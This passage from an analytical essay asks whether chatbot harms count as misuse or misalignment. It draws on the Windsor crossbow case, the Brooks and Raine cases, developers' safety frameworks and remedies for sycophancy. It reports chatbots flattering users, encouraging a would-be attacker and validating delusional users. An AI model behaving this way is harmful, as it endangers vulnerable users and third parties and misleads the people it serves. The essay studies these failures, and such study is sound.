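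Several readers disagreed. Steven Byrnes pointed out that people often get blamed for accidents. He agreed that accident and misuse do not cover every case, but still wanted to distinguish what a system's designers intended from what they never wanted. Rohin Shah, who later led the work on Google DeepMind's scheme, gave the example of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which people call accidents while blaming Boeing. He thought Krueger's preferred word, "structural", was more suggestive than "accident" of no one in particular being at fault. Krueger replied to Byrnes that intentions are best thought of as incomplete specifications, so the distinction is less clear than it looks.

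Krueger's objection shifts attention from Chail and Sarai to the company that sold a loving companion to anyone who wanted one. The public record doesn't show whether the company foresaw customers like Chail. In the case of GPT-4o, OpenAI is on record as having knowingly left a sycophantic version in place, which supports Krueger. Byrnes's line between misuse and misalignment is still useful, provided that people redraw it each time a company learns something new about its model.

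### Whose values, and who did what

In *Misalignment and misuse*, Katja Grace (2020) argues that a bad outcome often reflects the values of several parties at once. She imagines a man called Bob who could save his business by buying an AI system that plans business strategy. He suspects that such systems will control everything within a few hundred years, but he buys it anyway, much as businesses buy petrol vehicles despite climate change. The systems eventually devote all the universe's resources to thriving 21st-century businesses.

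The outcome suggests misalignment because the AI's strange values prevail, but it also suggests misuse because Bob chose it knowingly. The legislators who left the choice to him may simply have made a mistake. Grace argues that Bob and the AI each got something they wanted at everyone else's expense, and that neither could have brought about the outcome alone.

Something similar happened on a small scale with Chail. He got the approval he wanted, and the app had a customer who wrote to it almost every night. The people put in danger were the Queen and her guards, who had no part in the conversation. But the comparison with Bob has limits. Sarai may have had nothing that deserves to be called values, and Chail, who came to believe he was talking to an angel, didn't understand what he was choosing as clearly as Bob did. Knowing whose values an outcome reflects also isn't enough to determine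 how much each party contributed to it.

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks that researchers collected from existing classifications, codes the cause of each risk in three separate ways rather than with a single label. It records whether a human or an AI system caused the risk, whether they did so intentionally, and whether the risk arose before or after the system's release. It codes unclear causes as "Other."

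If the Windsor attack were coded as one event, it would be a human's intentional act after release, and the entry would omit the chatbot, Sarai. It is better to make two entries, one for Chail's attempt and one for Sarai's encouragement, which an AI system produced without (as far as anyone knows) intending harm. The repository's timing code is still too coarse, because it records only whether the harm came before or after the product's release. It also matters whether the user's intention came before the conversations. Chail's came before his first message, whereas Allan Brooks had no mission to warn the authorities until he had been talking to ChatGPT about his mathematics.

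Incident databases can easily lose this kind of detail. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Chatbot Encouraged Attempted Assassination of Queen Elizabeth II* (2023) describes a chatbot that supported a man's violent intentions and so contributed indirectly to an attempted attack. That is accurate. But it doesn't mention that he bought the crossbow before he had the app, or that he credited the same chatbot with making him stop. (The entry dates from July 2023, three months before the sentencing.)

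### What such cases say about alignment

People who agree that a chatbot contributed to a harm can still disagree about what this shows about AI. The essay *AI Induced Psychosis* treats delusional spirals as early evidence that AI systems acquire drives nobody chose. It appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the dangers of superhuman AI.

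The essay observes that the models can explain why one shouldn't flatter a person who is losing touch with reality, but do it anyway, and that they kept doing it for months after the companies started trying to stop them. It compares this with a man called John, who agrees that flattery inflames psychosis and then tells his pre-psychotic friends that they are geniuses. Nobody should give John a lot of power, even if those friends would have fallen ill without him. The comparison is a good reply to the objection that the victims were already vulnerable, because a harmful disposition can be real even if it changed nothing in a particular case.

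The essay also answers the question of whether Gemini could slide into the same kind of conversation as ChatGPT. The Brooks case left this open because Gemini had judged his discoveries in a fresh conversation. The New York Times later tested Gemini and found that it could.

The rival interpretation is that training worked too well. People give high ratings to chatbots that agree with them, and companies keep the models that users return to. Many people also want compulsive games and endless news feeds. On this view, the models are giving users and markets what they reward, so there is no alien drive to explain. Sometimes a company asks for the behaviour outright, as xAI did when it instructed a companion character to be extremely jealous.

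Chail's messages fit either account. Sarai could have replied as it did because the app was built to be loving, or because training left behind a stranger tendency. Seeing what happens when a developer tries to remove the behaviour can help tell the two apart.

If rewards explain sycophancy, changing the training should largely get rid of it, and users may like the result less. OpenAI reported roughly this for GPT-5. In an announcement quoted in the essay, the company said it had added examples that would normally lead to over-agreement and taught the model not to agree. The rate of sycophancy fell from 14.5% to less than 6% on tests designed to provoke it, and OpenAI noted that such reductions can lower user satisfaction.

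If training leaves a model with deeper drives, a fix should hide the familiar symptom while related symptoms appear elsewhere. Some evidence also supports this. Ibrahim and colleagues trained models for warmth, and the models made factual errors that no one had rewarded. *DelusionEval* found that newer models were not reliably better when continuing real users' conversations, although they do well with invented ones.

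The reward explanation needs fewer assumptions and accounts for most of what researchers know about sycophancy. The essay's conclusion that "you don't get what you train for" is a strange description of April 2025, when OpenAI trained a model on approval and got one that sought approval, though this wasn't what the company wanted. The essay is also hard to refute with this example, because it predicts that companies will eventually patch the problem and says that a patch would leave the underlying cause untouched. It does concede that, unlike in the book's main fear, the models show no strategy for causing delusions. For example, ChatGPT does not ask a deluded hedge fund manager to pay vulnerable people to chat with it.

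The disagreement affects what should be done next. If the problem comes from what users and markets reward, a company could fix it but may have a financial reason not to. If it comes from how developers grow AI systems, good incentives will not be enough to fix it.

### Where developers file the problem

The large developers put this behaviour in different places in their safety documents, and none of those places fits it very well.

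Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) lists the abilities with which a model could pose severe risks. It classes harmful manipulation as misuse, alongside weapons and cyberattacks, and defines misuse as harm by "threat actors". But the threshold for harmful manipulation doesn't mention threat actors. A model reaches it by being able to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a reasonable result. A model that did this without being asked would qualify, and the safeguards that would then apply include user verification, account moderation and the detection of jailbreaks (tricks that get round a model's safety training).

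That list also includes safety training, so the label does not rule out retraining. But the framework's misalignment section wouldn't cover a flattering chatbot either, because its lowest threshold depends on whether a model could evade oversight and undermine human control, and flattery happens openly. Google DeepMind calls the manipulation threshold exploratory and says Google's other safety practices deal with risks outside the framework.

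Google DeepMind's own research goes beyond this classification. Its March study of manipulation measured both how well Gemini manipulates people and how prone it is to do so. The second is a disposition, but Google DeepMind (2026) still presented the work as a way to make sure that AI "can't be misused".

OpenAI once tracked persuasion as a severe risk but later stopped. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself, and separately lists risks that need more research. Persuasion is on neither list. An appendix describes safeguards against malicious users and against a misaligned model, but none for cases where a model flatters a well-meaning user.

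The framework took effect on 15 April 2025, nine days before OpenAI began releasing the update that it withdrew for flattery. Sycophancy probably would not have qualified as a tracked risk anyway, because the framework requires harm that is immediate or impossible to remedy. Sycophancy works slowly, and OpenAI can retrain or withdraw a model. The harm must also be severe, which the framework defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A persuasion category would have missed the problem too, because it would have measured whether a model can change people's minds, and GPT-4o was leaving them unchanged.

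Critics still thought the removal was wrong. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on LessWrong, accepted that society has to deal with some aspects of persuasion but argued that this did not excuse OpenAI. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now regard persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or might have included it in its existing work.

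PYMNTS's *OpenAI Seeks AI Safety-Focused 'Head of Preparedness'* reports that Sam Altman advertised for the role in December 2025 and wrote that the year had brought "a preview" of what models could do to mental health. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* had already introduced tests for unhealthy emotional reliance and for mental health, and put them under "disallowed content". This treats the behaviour as a kind of reply the model mustn't give, so OpenAI doesn't have to decide whose fault it is.

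A new version of the framework may change this. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework because its Astra model had come close to a critical level of hacking ability. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still judged the model by the existing framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, still uses the old pair of terms in a section on protecting released models against "misuse and misalignment at scale".

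Anthropic treats the behaviour as a matter of alignment. In its automated audits, one AI model plays users in invented situations and another scores the tested model's behaviour. The scores include "encouragement of user delusion", deceiving the user and cooperating with misuse. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, Anthropic found that models from both companies sometimes validated the beliefs of simulated users who seemed manic or psychotic. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were especially prone to this. They often pushed back at first but became encouraging after a few turns.

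That September, Anthropic listed a weaker tendency to encourage delusional thinking among the improvements in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 also did far better than Sonnet 4 on the 30-day script that Sterna and colleagues used, which independently supports Anthropic's claim. Treating the problem as a tendency of the model is the most natural of the three classifications, because an audit of the model's behaviour measures that tendency directly, without assuming that anyone meant harm. The weakness of such an audit is that its users are simulated.

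### What the label changes

A developer that blames a harm on the user will refuse requests, watch accounts and ban people, but it will retrain the model if it blames the model's tendencies. A commenter on Krueger's post, zeshen, defended the old categories because different causes need different remedies. In zeshen's example, safety rules prevent someone from mistaking a real gun for a prop, while preventing a school shooting takes different laws and better security.

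| Remedy | What it might have done in Chail's case |
|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | Blocked the advice about going earlier, but perhaps not the praise, since he was confiding rather than asking for help |
| Banning him from the app | Ended the encouragement, and also removed the companion whose words he said had stopped him |
| Watching for danger and alerting the police | Possibly led to his arrest before he reached Windsor |
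| Retraining the model | Removed "very wise" and kept "your purpose is to live", but left him with a plan and a crossbow |

The table is guesswork about one man, but it suggests that the remedy should depend on whether the user's intention came before the conversation or grew out of it. Chail's intention came first, so a better chatbot might not have been enough, and somebody needed to find him. When the intention grows out of the conversation, as it did with Brooks, changing the model's responses matters more than finding the user. Valentina Pitardi, who studies companion apps at the University of Surrey, told the BBC that their makers should work with experts who can spot dangerous situations and "take the person out of the app". That would have helped Chail most if it had also put him in contact with a doctor or a police officer.

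The best evidence that any remedy has reduced these behaviours comes from changes to the models. In October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT with help from more than 170 experts in mental health and medicine. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that replies that broke the company's rules became 65% to 80% less common, depending on the subject. In tests, the share of replies that followed the rules rose from 27% to 92% for psychosis and from 77% to 91% for suicide.

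OpenAI's figures measure how well ChatGPT's replies follow OpenAI's own rules, and nobody has shown that fewer people came to harm because of the changes. But outside researchers have found changes in the same direction, such as GPT-5.2's much safer replies to Lee, the simulated user with delusions.

According to OpenAI, the October update retrained the model to recognise distress and calm conversations down, but it also gave users more access to crisis hotlines, reminded them to take breaks and moved sensitive conversations to safer models. The system can move a conversation without judging the user, because it only has to detect that the conversation has become dangerous, whether a troubled person or an agreeable model made it so.

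Remedies aimed at users have a weaker record in the cases that can be checked. OpenAI's software raised hundreds of flags over Adam Raine's chats, but none ended a conversation, according to his family's lawyers. That was mainly a failure to act on the monitoring. Training a model to refuse doesn't seem to make it less sycophantic either. Ordinary safety data did little to help in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, and the warmer models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained still refused harmful requests.

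Bans are the hardest remedy to evaluate. A company can score a model's replies before and after retraining, but a banned user drops out of its data and can switch to another app. Retraining may therefore look better than bans partly because its effects are easier to measure. But retraining also has a clear advantage in reaching people no monitoring system would flag, including those who ask a chatbot whether they were wrong and only want to hear that they weren't.
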